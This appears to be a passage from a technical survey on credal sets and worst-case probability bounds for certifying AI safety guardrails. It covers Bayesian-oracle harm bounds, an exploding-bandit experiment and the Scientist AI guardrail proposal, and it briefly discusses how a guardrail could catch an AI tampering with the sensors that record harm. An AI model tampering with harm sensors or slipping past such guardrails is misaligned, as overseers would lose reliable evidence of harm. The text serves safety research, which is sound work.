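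If the bettor gives $H$ the probability $p$, bet A has expected value $15-25p$ and bet B has $25p-10$. The bettor accepts A when $p$ is below 0.6 and B when $p$ is above 0.4, so a bettor with a single prior always accepts at least one. If the bettor instead has a credal set in which $p$ runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the lowest expected value is $-\$5$ for A and $-\$7.50$ for B. A bettor who applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately will therefore refuse both.

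One repair is to forbid the bettor from refusing B after refusing A. Elga objects that the earlier refusal changes neither the bettor's beliefs about $H$ nor the money at stake in B, so it should not affect whether B is acceptable.

Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich defended the worst-case rule in *Unsharp Sharpness* (2014), and a bettor who follows it and looks ahead avoids the trap. After accepting A, the bettor will accept B, because accepting B guarantees $5 and refusing it leaves a worst case of $-\$5$. After refusing A, the bettor will refuse B and end with nothing. Accepting A therefore leads to a certain $5 and refusing it to a certain $0, so the bettor accepts A. Elga can answer that someone who had refused A by mistake would still refuse B.

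Jake Chandler replied in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (2014) that Elga's principle is too strong, and that at least one theory of choice with sets satisfies a slightly weaker version. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014) that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without Elga's stronger assumptions. These replies are convincing for a bettor who knows in advance that both bets will be offered. A bettor who doesn't know this may well refuse both, but then it is harder to call the refusals foolish.

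### A prior over the members

Another proposal is to keep the set and assign probabilities to its members. For a single draw, this is equivalent to using a single prior, the weighted average of the members. If the bettor treats black and yellow alike, the average probability of black is 1/3, so the tickets on red and black are worth the same.

The extra layer matters when the bettor can learn from draws. Suppose the bettor considers every number of black balls from 0 to 60 equally likely, then sees a black ball drawn and replaced. The probability that the next ball is black rises from 0.33 to 0.45. For a bettor who knew that exactly thirty balls were black, it would stay at 0.33.

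*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) keeps the second layer distinct by applying a curved function $\varphi$ to each member's expected value before taking the average. If the bettor gives probability 1/2 each to an urn with no black balls and one with no yellow balls, and $\varphi$ is the square root, the ticket on black is worth as much as a certain $16.67, compared with $33.33 for red. "Red or yellow" is worth $62.20, compared with $66.67 for "black or yellow". The model reproduces both of Ellsberg's preferences, but the bettor has to justify the weights and the curve.

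### A set for deciding and a set for proving

These arguments concern a set that represents someone's beliefs and guides their choices. A safety verifier instead uses a set as the range over which a claim must hold. In the relief valve example, the verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues describe either proves or fails to prove that $P(\text{shut})\le0.03$ for every $P$ in the set, and the result does not depend on anyone's preferences. People who think Ellsberg's bettors are irrational, or who reject uncertainty aversion, can therefore accept the proof.

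Elga's argument does not refute such a bound either, but it applies to how engineers use certificates. In the plant with two valves and one fluid, each valve alone has an upper failure probability of 0.05, so a verifier that considers the valves separately rejects both. A combined system that picks a valve at random has a failure probability of exactly 0.03 and passes. As with the bets, rejecting each option separately misses a safe combination. Engineers can avoid this by submitting the whole policy to the verifier, but this is harder for a safeguard that has to approve actions one at a time.

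The argument for a prior over the members is stronger. If the engineers have grounds for weighting the members, a worst-case bound ignores those grounds. Whether that is a loss depends on the specification. Suppose again that three quarters of valves come from a production line with failure probability 0.01 and the rest from one with 0.05. The average over all plants is 0.02, which satisfies a limit of 0.03 on the average. If the same limit applies to each plant, a quarter of the plants exceed it, because their valves have a failure probability of 0.05.

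The objection that a set's endpoints are arbitrary applies in full to both betting and safety proofs. Anyone who rejects a prior because its weights are invented must explain why the bounds 0.01 and 0.05 are not invented too. A badly chosen set leads to odd prices in betting and, in a proof, can lead to a certificate for a dangerous plant. The objections that new evidence can widen a set and that worst-case choices give up too much also affect both uses and need separate treatment.

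### Bounding harm with a single prior

The main alternative to a fixed credal set is to keep one prior and change how the safeguard uses it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al.) compares the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. If the committee acts only when its most worried member considers the action safe enough, it is protected whichever member is right. But some members are barely credible, so their worries should count for less.

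A theory $\tau$ gives probabilities for observations and for a harmful event $H$ in a context $x$, which includes the proposed action. The learner starts with a prior over a countable list of theories and updates it on the observations so far, $Z_{1:t}$. The prior gives the true theory, $\tau^*$, positive probability.

The simpler result applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two theories on the list are the same distribution. The safeguard looks for a theory that is both plausible and alarming. Write $w(\tau)$ for a theory's posterior probability and $h(\tau)$ for the probability of harm it gives in the context $x$. The safeguard picks a theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of the two:

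$$w(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau)=\max_{\tau}\,w(\tau)\,h(\tau).$$

With probability one, there is some number of observations $N$ after which the harm probability under $\tilde\tau$ is at least as high as under the true theory $\tau^*$. This is because, after enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability on the list. A different theory can then be the maximiser only if it gives a higher probability of harm, which offsets its lower posterior probability.

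The theorem gives no value for $N$, and the bound can fail before $N$ is reached. Suppose the learner gives equal prior weight to valve failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, and the valve opens on the first 53 commands. The posterior probabilities are then about 0.90 and 0.10. Multiplying each by its failure probability gives 0.009 and 0.005. The safeguard selects the theory with the larger product, so it reports 0.01 as its bound. If the true failure probability is 0.05, the valve still has about a 7 per cent chance of opening on all 53 commands.

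### Dependent data and the plausibility threshold

An AI system's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, the paper bounds how far the posterior probability of the true theory can fall. If the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of its posterior probability never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this property has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior probability, however long the learner runs.

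The safeguard ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps those that are plausible enough relative to the ones above them. If $\tau_n$ is the theory in place $n$, the set it keeps is

$$\mathcal{I}^{\alpha}=\Big\{\tau_n:\;P(\tau_n\mid Z_{1:t})\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{m\le n}P(\tau_m\mid Z_{1:t})\Big\}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the plausibility threshold. If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds at every time and in every context:

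$$P(H_t=1\mid Z_{1:t},\tau^*,x_t)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in\mathcal{I}^{\alpha}}P(H_t=1\mid Z_{1:t},\tau,x_t).$$

For the two-valve list with $\delta=0.05$, the threshold $\alpha$ must be below 0.025. At $\alpha=0.024$, the theory with failure probability 0.05 is still in the set after 53 successes, so the bound is 0.05 and the safeguard refuses. That theory leaves the set only after 90 successes in a row, and a valve with failure probability 0.05 has about a 1 per cent chance of producing such a run.

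When $\alpha$ is below 1, the set is finite, and adding all mixtures of its members makes it a credal set, so this alternative also relies on a worst case. The set usually shrinks as the learner rules out theories.

Someone still has to choose $\alpha$, and the theorem ties it to the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody can identify. Suppose the prior halves at each place on an infinite list of theories. If the true theory is in thirtieth place, its prior probability is below one in a billion, and $\alpha$ must be even smaller. No fixed threshold works for every place on the list. An engineer who picks one assumes that the true theory has at least a certain prior probability, much as picking 0.05 as the upper endpoint assumes that the valve is no worse than that.

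The maximum has an advantage over an average when someone could tamper with the evidence of harm. One theory might predict harm, and another might predict only that the sensors record harm. While the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, however much there is. With a low enough threshold, the set is likely to contain both. If the theory of actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the safeguard can refuse the first attempt to tamper.

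### The exploding bandit

The paper tests its guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent can see each arm's ten random binary features. A hidden list of ten binary weights determines each arm's average reward, and every pull adds random noise. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a limit set near the average reward of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

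There are 1,024 possible lists of weights, few enough for exact Bayesian updating. Each guardrail rejects an arm when its estimate of the probability of an explosion is above a cutoff. One uses the bound for independent data, although the data here are dependent. Another uses the bound for dependent data with various values of $\alpha$. A third averages the probability of an explosion over the posterior, and a fourth uses the true weights, which would not be available in practice.

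Across 10,000 episodes, the dependent-data guardrail with $\alpha$ near 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The independent-data guardrail was about as cautious as the dependent-data one with a low $\alpha$. Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at a cutoff of 0.1, because a risk of 0.1 on each of 25 pulls gives a probability of about 0.93 of at least one explosion.

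With 1,024 equally likely lists, a guarantee at $\delta=0.05$ requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. For larger values, the bound held more often than the theory guaranteed, but mainly for safer actions, whose risk the guardrail overestimated. When the true probability of an explosion was 0.5, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated it. The true weights are always on the learner's list, so the experiment tests the drawbacks of caution but not the effects of model error.

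Some of this overcaution might never go away. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists among its open problems simple theories that fit any amount of data but wrongly predict harm from safe actions, and suggests that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help. Introducing the paper on an online forum, one co-author agreed that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part and described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

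### When the true theory is not on the list

Both bounds fail for the corroded valve introduced at the start. Its real failure probability is 0.05, but the learner's list contains only 0.01 and 0.02, so no choice of $\alpha$ can produce a bound above 0.02. The learner does settle on 0.02, the closer of the two, but in other cases it never settles. For example, if a coin is fair and the learner's only two theories assign it equal biases in opposite directions, the learner will become almost certain of each in turn, infinitely often.

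*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft critique, argues that checking whether the list contains the truth amounts to checking the world model, which is the problem the bound was meant to solve. It adds that the guarantee has no weaker form that holds when the condition fails. This is true of the theorem, but a small gap in the list need not cause a large error. If the list has failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 and the true probability is 0.033, the learner will converge on 0.03. The safeguard will then approve a valve that exceeds the tolerance by 0.003.

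A fixed credal set of failure rates from 0.01 to 0.05 contains 0.033 and every other value in the range, none of which needs positive prior probability. Assuming that the true rate lies in this range is therefore weaker than assuming that it is on a list of exact values. But unless the engineers have a rule for updating the set, its upper bound will still be 0.05 after a million commands with a failure rate of 0.02.

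### Single priors over partial models

A single prior may not need a complete theory of the world. In the research poster *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen propose models that predict only when they are "active". A weather model would be active when the next observation concerns the weather, and a valve model when the controller sends a command. In ordinary Bayesian learning, every theory must predict everything, so engineers can't build a world model from separate expert theories that they can audit one by one.

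Tyra Burgess reports a proof that if the collection contains an accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate when that model is active. The poster's work on harm is unfinished. Burgess aims to relax the requirement that the true world model be on the list and to confirm that bounds like the oracle paper's still hold. If this succeeds, the plant's engineers would need an accurate model of the valve but not of the weather. They would still need to know that the valve model was active and accurate in the situation that matters.

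Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves a related result for an idealised learner. Solomonoff induction mixes all hypotheses that a computer program can express, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Kusum describes an earlier result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the ordinary version can fail to learn even a simple partial rule. In their example, every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and an adversary chooses the other bits using the learner's predictions. The ordinary learner never becomes reliably confident in the repeated bits, but a normalised version does learn such rules.

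Kusum's version adds a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can themselves consult it. A partial model gives a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the probability that the next bit is 1, and both may depend on the history. The processes that respect these bounds form a credal set. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the learner's forecast at step $t$ and the permitted interval. For every process $\mu$ in the set,

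$$2\,E_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^{\,2}\Big]\;\le\;\big(K(l,u)+C\big)\ln 2,$$

where $K(l,u)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the two bounds and $C$ is a constant.

The proof compares the learner with a rival that copies the learner's forecasts but moves any forecast outside the interval to the nearest endpoint. The rival is one of the hypotheses in the learner's mixture, so the learner's predictions can be worse than the rival's by at most a fixed total amount. If $K(l,u)+C$ is 100 bits, the learner's forecast will be more than 0.1 outside the interval on average on fewer than 3,500 steps over an infinite future.

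A single prior can therefore learn a credal set even if the true process is not one of its hypotheses. However, its forecast can end up anywhere in the interval, which is a problem for safety. If the valve's real failure probability is 0.05 and the partial model allows anything from 0.01 to 0.05, a forecast of 0.01 satisfies the theorem. A verifier would need the upper endpoint, and Kusum's theorem does not provide a harm bound. Infra-Bayesian learning addresses this by putting the prior over sets and applying the worst-case rule within each set.

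### A guardrail relative to the posterior

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor, called Scientist AI, that learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language. Its training must never reward it for the effects of its answers. LawZero, where Bengio and several co-authors work, intends it as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems.

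Their central theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would carry too high a risk of harm if deployed behind the guardrail. The bound is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up of any group with about the same training loss, multiplied by a factor for how much training might favour dangerous predictors by accident. They argue that this share is tiny because such harm requires many coordinated errors, which few predictors in any group would make. Both numbers need to be small, and the case for that rests partly on plausibility arguments.

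The theorem measures risk under the posterior rather than under the real process. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes due to too little data. Their guardrail also compares the predicted harm of acting with that of abstaining, instead of searching for the most alarming plausible theory. With the two valve hypotheses and 53 successes, the posterior's average failure probability is 0.014. A guardrail that compared this average with the tolerance of 0.03 would approve the valve, whereas one that used the 2024 bound of 0.05 would reject it.

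## Building the set from data and expert judgement

Engineers who use a credal set must decide which distributions belong in it. Suppose the chemical plant buys a new type of relief valve and tests it with 1,000 commands, of which 3 fail. A stricter specification now allows a failure probability of at most 0.005. The observed rate of 0.003 is below that limit, but whether the valve gets a certificate depends on how the engineers build the set from the test results.

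### Confidence intervals

An exact binomial interval contains every failure probability that is reasonably compatible with the test. If the valve fails with the same probability $p$ on each of $n$ commands, independently, the number of failures $X$ has a binomial distribution. After $x$ failures, the ends of the interval are the values $p_L$ and $p_U$ that satisfy

$$P(X\ge x\mid p_L)=\delta/2,\qquad P(X\le x\mid p_U)=\delta/2.$$

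The engineers supply the two counts and choose $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$ the interval runs from 0.0006 to 0.0087, so the verifier refuses the certificate. A valve with a failure probability of 0.0087 would have a 2.5 per cent chance of failing three times or fewer.

Whatever the real failure probability is, at least 95 per cent of such tests produce an interval that contains it. This guarantee weakens when a world model has many components. If the engineers compute intervals for 20 independent components, the chance that at least one upper end is too low can reach 40 per cent. Dividing $\delta$ by 20 reduces that chance to at most 2.5 per cent, but raises the upper end of the valve's interval to 0.0127.

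The interval is also based on the assumptions that failures are independent and that the valve will be used in the plant as it was used in the test. If all three failures came in the same cold week, independence is doubtful and the interval is probably too narrow.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

A Bayesian would start from a prior over the failure probability. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) points out that a uniform prior, which might seem neutral, depends on how one groups the outcomes. With two outcomes, "opens" and "stays shut", a uniform prior gives failure an expected probability of 1/2. If the engineers split "stays shut" into "jammed" and "blocked", this rises to 2/3.

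Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model avoids the choice by using a whole set of priors. Each prior gives outcome $j$ an expected probability $t_j$ and counts as much as $s$ observations. After outcome $j$ has occurred $n_j$ times in $N$ trials, its expected probability is $(n_j+s\,t_j)/(N+s)$. The model fixes $s$ and allows every $t_j$ between 0 and 1. Letting $t_j$ approach those two limits gives the bounds, as *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) explains:

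$$\underline{P}(j)=\frac{n_j}{N+s},\qquad \overline{P}(j)=\frac{n_j+s}{N+s}.$$

With $s=2$, the valve's failure probability lies between 3/1002 and 5/1002, or about 0.0030 and 0.0050. The upper end is just below the limit, so this time the valve passes.

The range is narrower because it shows only how much the prediction for the next command depends on the prior. Each prior gives one prediction, which already averages over all the failure rates that remain plausible. The real rate may lie outside the range, and a valve with a failure probability of 0.005 would have a 26 per cent chance of doing at least as well in the test. If the engineers instead take the central 95 per cent range of each posterior and set $s=1$, the lowest and highest ends are exactly those of the binomial interval, 0.0006 and 0.0087.

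Walley suggested a value of $s$ between 1 and 2. A larger $s$ always gives a wider range that contains the range from a smaller $s$, as *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014) notes for a related model. That paper chooses $s$ so that the first observation halves the range, which would mean $s=1$ in Walley's model, and acknowledges that this choice is subjective.

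Engineers can also restrict $t_j$ to a range that experts give them, but a small $s$ can then be dangerous. Suppose experts put a valve's failure probability between 0.001 and 0.01, and the valve then opens on 100 commands in a row. With $s=2$ the upper bound falls from 0.01 to 0.0002, although a valve with a failure probability of 0.01 would open 100 times in a row 37 per cent of the time. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) found the same problem with events that disable several components at once. It concluded that the model with $s=2$ learns too fast from zero counts, and favoured a range of values for $s$. If $s$ can be anything from 2 to 100, the upper bound in the example is 0.005. If a short run without failures pushes the bound far below the experts' range, that is a sign that $s$ is too small.

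### Contamination sets

Both methods so far assume that every command is like the ones in the test. A contamination set drops this assumption for a small share of them. It mixes a nominal distribution $P_0$ with an arbitrary distribution $Q$:

$$\mathcal{C}=\{(1-\varepsilon)P_0+\varepsilon Q\;:\;Q\text{ any distribution}\}.$$

An event $A$ has lower probability $(1-\varepsilon)P_0(A)$ and upper probability $(1-\varepsilon)P_0(A)+\varepsilon$. Suppose the engineers take 0.003 as the nominal failure probability and set $\varepsilon=0.01$, because they think at most one command in a hundred will come in conditions the test did not include. The failure probability then ranges from about 0.0030 to 0.0130, and the verifier does not issue the certificate.

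Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model is a contamination set around the observed frequencies, with $\varepsilon=s/(N+s)$. For the valve this is 2/1002, or about 0.002. In this model $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the test gets larger, even if the failure rate stays the same, whereas in an ordinary contamination set it stays at the value the engineers chose.

| Construction | 3 failures in 1,000 | 3,000 failures in 1,000,000 |
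|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial interval, 95 per cent | 0.0006 to 0.0087 | 0.0029 to 0.0031 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, $s=2$ | 0.0030 to 0.0050 | 0.0030 to 0.0030 |
| Contamination set, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 0.0030 to 0.0130 | 0.0030 to 0.0130 |

More trials of the same kind reduce the sampling error that the binomial interval covers, but not the difference between test and plant that the contamination set covers. Because the contamination set ignores sampling error, engineers who worry about both could contaminate the upper end of the binomial interval instead, which gives 0.0187.

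Every possible event has an upper probability of at least $\varepsilon$, so a set with $\varepsilon=0.01$ can't be used to prove that a valve's failure probability is at most 0.005, even if the valve never failed in a test. But 0.01 is too small if 3 per cent of the commands in the plant's logs came in untested conditions.

### Balls around a nominal distribution

Another option is to admit every distribution within some distance $\rho$, the radius, of the nominal one. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the set is

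$$\mathcal{C}=\{P\;:\;D(P_0\,\|\,P)\le\rho\}.$$

If $P_0$ is the vector of frequencies from $n$ trials, this ball contains exactly the distributions that give the data a likelihood of at least $e^{-n\rho}$ times the maximum likelihood. For the valve, a ball of radius 0.0023 contains every failure probability whose likelihood is at least a tenth of the maximum, from 0.0006 to 0.0084. This range is close to the binomial interval because both measure compatibility with the same test.

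Some methods swap the arguments and limit $D(P\,\|\,P_0)$. The order matters for safety because this divergence is infinite whenever $P$ gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under $P_0$. If the nominal model gives zero probability to the tank's pressure exceeding the limit, so does every distribution in the ball, however large the radius. A worst-case probability that stays at zero as the radius grows is therefore a warning that the nominal model gives the failure zero probability.

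The Wasserstein distance doesn't have this problem. It is the smallest cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance:

$$W(P_0,P)=\min_{\pi}\,E_{\pi}[d(X,Y)].$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over the joint distributions in which $X$ has distribution $P_0$ and $Y$ has distribution $P$. Suppose the tank pressure is exactly 8 bar under the nominal model, the limit is 10 bar and the radius $\rho$ is 0.1 bar. The worst distribution moves 5 per cent of the probability up by 2 bar, so the upper probability of exceeding the limit is 0.05. More generally, if the nominal model gives zero probability to states within a distance $d$ of the unsafe region, the upper probability is at most $\rho/d$.

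Engineers can compare this radius with a physical quantity, such as the average error of a pressure gauge. But they also have to choose a distance $d(X,Y)$ that reflects what can actually go wrong. An event that either happens or doesn't has no natural distance between its two outcomes. If that distance is set to 1, a ball of radius 0.002 around the valve's observed rate is just the range from 0.001 to 0.005. If the distance between the frequencies in later operation and the nominal distribution exceeds $\rho$ by more than sampling error can explain, the ball was too small.

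### Convex hulls of experts and models

Sometimes engineers have several candidate distributions and no reason to prefer one. The natural set is then their convex hull:

$$\mathcal{C}=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_iP_i\;:\;\lambda_i\ge0,\ \sum_i\lambda_i=1\Big\}.$$

If three experts put the failure probability at 0.002, 0.003 and 0.006, the set runs from 0.002 to 0.006 and the verifier refuses the certificate. The method assumes that the true probability lies between the lowest and highest estimates. If all three experts relied on the same data sheet for clean water, their agreement is weak evidence about a corrosive fluid. One check is to leave out each expert in turn. If the hull of the other experts' estimates often excludes the omitted estimate, it probably often excludes the true probability too.

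*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta et al., 2023) applies the same idea to neural networks. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. The user specifies several priors over the weights and several likelihoods, which in practice are different network architectures. The method trains one network for each pair, so three priors and two architectures require six networks. It then takes the convex hull of the networks' predictive distributions. For a new input, it reports a region of outcomes that has at least a chosen probability, such as 0.9, under every distribution in the hull. It computes a region for each network and takes their union.

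The baseline was an ensemble that averages the networks into one distribution. On simulated racing cars, the hull's 90 per cent regions contained a car's entire predicted path in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for the average. When the cars drove racing lines unlike those in the training data, the share of single steps inside the region fell from 99 to 98 per cent for the hull and from 96 to 92 per cent for the average. The hull's regions are also wider than the average's, which by itself would raise the hull's figures.

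A second experiment tested whether the extra width helps a controller. An artificial pancreas gave insulin to simulated patients who, unlike those in the training data, ate meals. With networks trained from different random seeds, using the hull reduced time at dangerous glucose levels by 2 to 5 per cent relative to using the average. With different architectures, the effect ranged from a 4.4 per cent reduction to a 3.8 per cent increase.

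Caprio and colleagues say that two to five priors and likelihoods are usually enough. But the networks in the racing experiment shared one architecture and differed only in their random seeds, so they may well have shared their mistakes. The numerical approximation can also merge several different posteriors into one, which makes the set too small. Caprio and colleagues prove that the hull is never further from the truth than any single member, but its upper bound can still be wrong. If the valve's real failure probability is 0.05, the range from 0.01 to 0.02 is closer to it than 0.01 alone, and a certificate based on either would still be wrong. Caprio and colleagues call the assumption that the sets contain the true prior and likelihood either strong or very hard to verify.

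### Learning a set from several data sets

Differences between past environments are more direct evidence about a new one. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that has several training sets, each from a different distribution, and must perform well on data from yet another. They describe several ways to build the credal set. One is to fit a distribution to each training set, contaminate it, and take the convex hull of the results.

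Another sets each outcome's lower probability to its smallest nonzero frequency in any training set. An outcome that is missing from one set but occurs in another therefore still gets a positive lower probability. In the paper's example, the first set contains three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the second contains six 5s and two 6s. The lower probabilities of 4, 5 and 6 are then 1/3, 1/3 and 1/4.

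This rule is unsafe for a verifier to use. The second training set contains no 4s, yet every distribution in the credal set gives 4 a probability of at least 1/3. The credal set therefore excludes the frequencies of one of the two data sets used to build it. If 4 stood for "the valve opens fully", the certificate would assume that this happens with probability at least 1/3, even though it never happened in one plant's data. Checking that the credal set contains the frequencies of every data set used to build it, within sampling error, would catch this mistake.

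The theory's main results bound a classifier's error. In the simplest case the learner has a finite list of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$, one of which makes no errors, and $n$ independent examples from some member of the credal set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most

$$\frac{\log|B|+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $B$ contains the classifiers whose error exceeds this bound under at least one corner of the credal set. The classical bound has $|\mathcal{H}|$ in place of $|B|$ and holds for every distribution, so it needs no credal set. In a synthetic test with 100 classifiers, the credal bound was 0.745 and the classical one 0.760 after 10 examples. After 500 examples the two were 0.01516 and 0.01520. This is a small gain in return for the extra assumption that the set contains the truth.

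A corollary is more useful for safety. If the training examples come from one member of the set and the classifier is then used on data from another, its error bound grows by at most $\eta$, the largest difference between the probabilities that any two members give to the same event. For a valve known to fail with probability between 0.01 and 0.05, $\eta$ is 0.04. Caprio and colleagues mention formal tests of whether the set contains the true distribution, but leave guaranteeing that it does to future work.

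### Conformal prediction as a credal set

Conformal prediction is a method that seems to offer such a guarantee. It turns any classifier into one that returns a set of labels $C(x)$ for each input $x$, and it uses a separate calibration sample to make the sets large enough. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the correct label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. One can read this as a credal set:

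$$\mathcal{C}(x)=\{P\;:\;P(C(x))\ge1-\alpha\}.$$

However, the guarantee is an average over inputs. If the label sets contain the true label with probability 0.99 on half of the inputs and 0.81 on the other half, the average is 0.90, which meets the guarantee for $\alpha=0.1$. But the credal set excludes the true distribution on the half where the probability is 0.81.

*probly* (Hofman, Damke et al., 2026), a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, reports how often this happens. It used images that several people had each labelled, and treated their vote shares as the true distribution. On MiceBone, a set of medical images, four conformal methods with $\alpha=0.1$ included the correct label about 90 per cent of the time, but the true distribution gave the label set a probability of at least 0.9 on only 74 to 79 per cent of the images. On synthetic data the figure was 61 to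 64 per cent. A verifier that used these credal sets for individual inputs would therefore often exclude the true distribution, even though the conformal coverage guarantee held.

Another approach is to apply conformal prediction to the distributions themselves. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, cite work by Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier that does this to build credal sets with a validity guarantee. The method requires calibration cases whose distributions are known, and the guarantee still holds only on average over inputs. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) does the reverse, deriving label sets from credal sets that it assumes contain the true distribution.

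### Do learned sets contain the truth?

Most data sets record only what happened, so nobody can check whether a predicted credal set contains the real distribution. The exceptions are data sets with many human labels per example. Löhr and colleagues used three of them: CIFAR-10H, which labels small photographs; ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another; and QualityMRI, in which radiologists rated medical scans. They scored each method by its coverage, the fraction of test examples whose distribution of human labels lies in the predicted set, and by its efficiency, one minus the average width of the probability intervals.

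Their own method keeps every model whose likelihood on the training data is at least $\alpha$ times that of the best model. They illustrate the threshold with a fair coin that lands heads six times in ten tosses. A threshold of 0.9 excludes the true probability of heads, 0.5, whose relative likelihood is about 0.82, while a threshold of 0.8 includes it.

Nobody can list all the neural networks above the threshold, and networks trained in the usual way cluster around the best one. The method therefore stops training early, at a different likelihood for each network. It also starts each network with a strong bias towards one label, so that together they initially cover every possible prediction and training narrows the set.

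In a comparison with four other methods, this one reached a wide range of coverage levels on ChaosNLI and high coverage on CIFAR-10 and QualityMRI. One of the others, which selects members from an ordinary ensemble, had low coverage at every setting because its networks' predictions were too similar. Another, which trains a network to output intervals directly, converged to nearly a single distribution. The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues confirms that higher coverage requires larger sets. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) reports a method that produces smaller sets on CIFAR-10 at high coverage and lets the user choose almost any point on this trade-off.

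In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), which tests membership exactly, a threshold of zero makes every model plausible. The credal set then contains every distribution, so it is certain to cover the true one but provides no information. Large sets can also make unfamiliar images harder to detect. Löhr and colleagues also used their credal sets to detect images unlike those in training, measuring the uncertainty about an image as the gap between the highest and lowest entropy (unpredictability of the outcome) in its set. When they lowered the threshold from 1 to 0.2, the score for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 0.95 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. They explain that a low threshold admits poorer models, which widens the gap on familiar images too.

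These measurements are the best direct evidence on whether learned sets contain the truth, but a safety case could not rest on them. Vote shares from 100 people are only a sample, and they describe disagreement between labellers rather than the behaviour of a physical system. Coverage is again an average, so a method could reach 95 per cent and still miss the rare inputs on which a controller is dangerous. The test examples also resemble the training examples, whereas a certificate has to hold in the plant, where inputs may differ from the training data.

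When the true distributions are unknown, a set can be tested only for calibration. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) tests whether some mixture of the models in the set makes predictions that match the observed frequencies. Every set that always contains the true distribution passes, but so can others. Suppose half of a plant's valves fail with probability 0.001 and half with 0.005. A model that predicts 0.003 for every valve is perfectly calibrated, so a set containing only that model passes even though it is wrong about every valve. The test can therefore show that a set is too small, but not that it is large enough.

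### Choosing the radius

In each of these constructions, someone has to choose a number or a list: the confidence level, $s$, $\varepsilon$, $\rho$, the likelihood threshold or the models in the hull. The posterior-based guardrails have the same problem with their plausibility threshold.

When sampling error is the only concern, the engineers choose how often they are willing to be wrong, and the number of trials determines the width of the set. They can make the set smaller by running more trials. Fifteen failures in 5,000 commands is the same rate as 3 in 1,000, but the upper end of the 95 per cent interval falls to 0.0049, which is low enough for the valve to pass.

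The distance between the test and the plant needs a different kind of evidence. Caprio and colleagues mention that researchers in continual learning, where a system learns a series of tasks, commonly assume that all the tasks lie in a ball with a radius "chosen by the user". For the valve, the engineers could compare failure rates at earlier plants and make the ball large enough to contain them all. If the new plant is exchangeable with $k$ earlier ones, its failure rate exceeds all of theirs with probability at most $1/(k+1)$. This bound is 17 per cent with five earlier plants and 5 per cent with 19, provided the engineers know each plant's rate accurately. An AI system operating in unprecedented conditions has no equivalent of earlier plants, so the radius rests on expert judgement alone.

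The developer usually knows the system best but also wants the certificate, and can get it by shrinking the set until the system passes. A regulator could fix the radius before anyone computes the bound. Alternatively, the developer could report the largest radius at which the system still passes and let others judge whether it is large enough. The valve with 3 failures in 1,000 commands meets the limit of 0.005 up to a contamination of about 0.002, or up to a one-sided confidence level of 74 per cent. A regulator who thinks that more than one command in five hundred will come in untested conditions can refuse the certificate without repeating the analysis.

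## Computing the worst-case probability of harm

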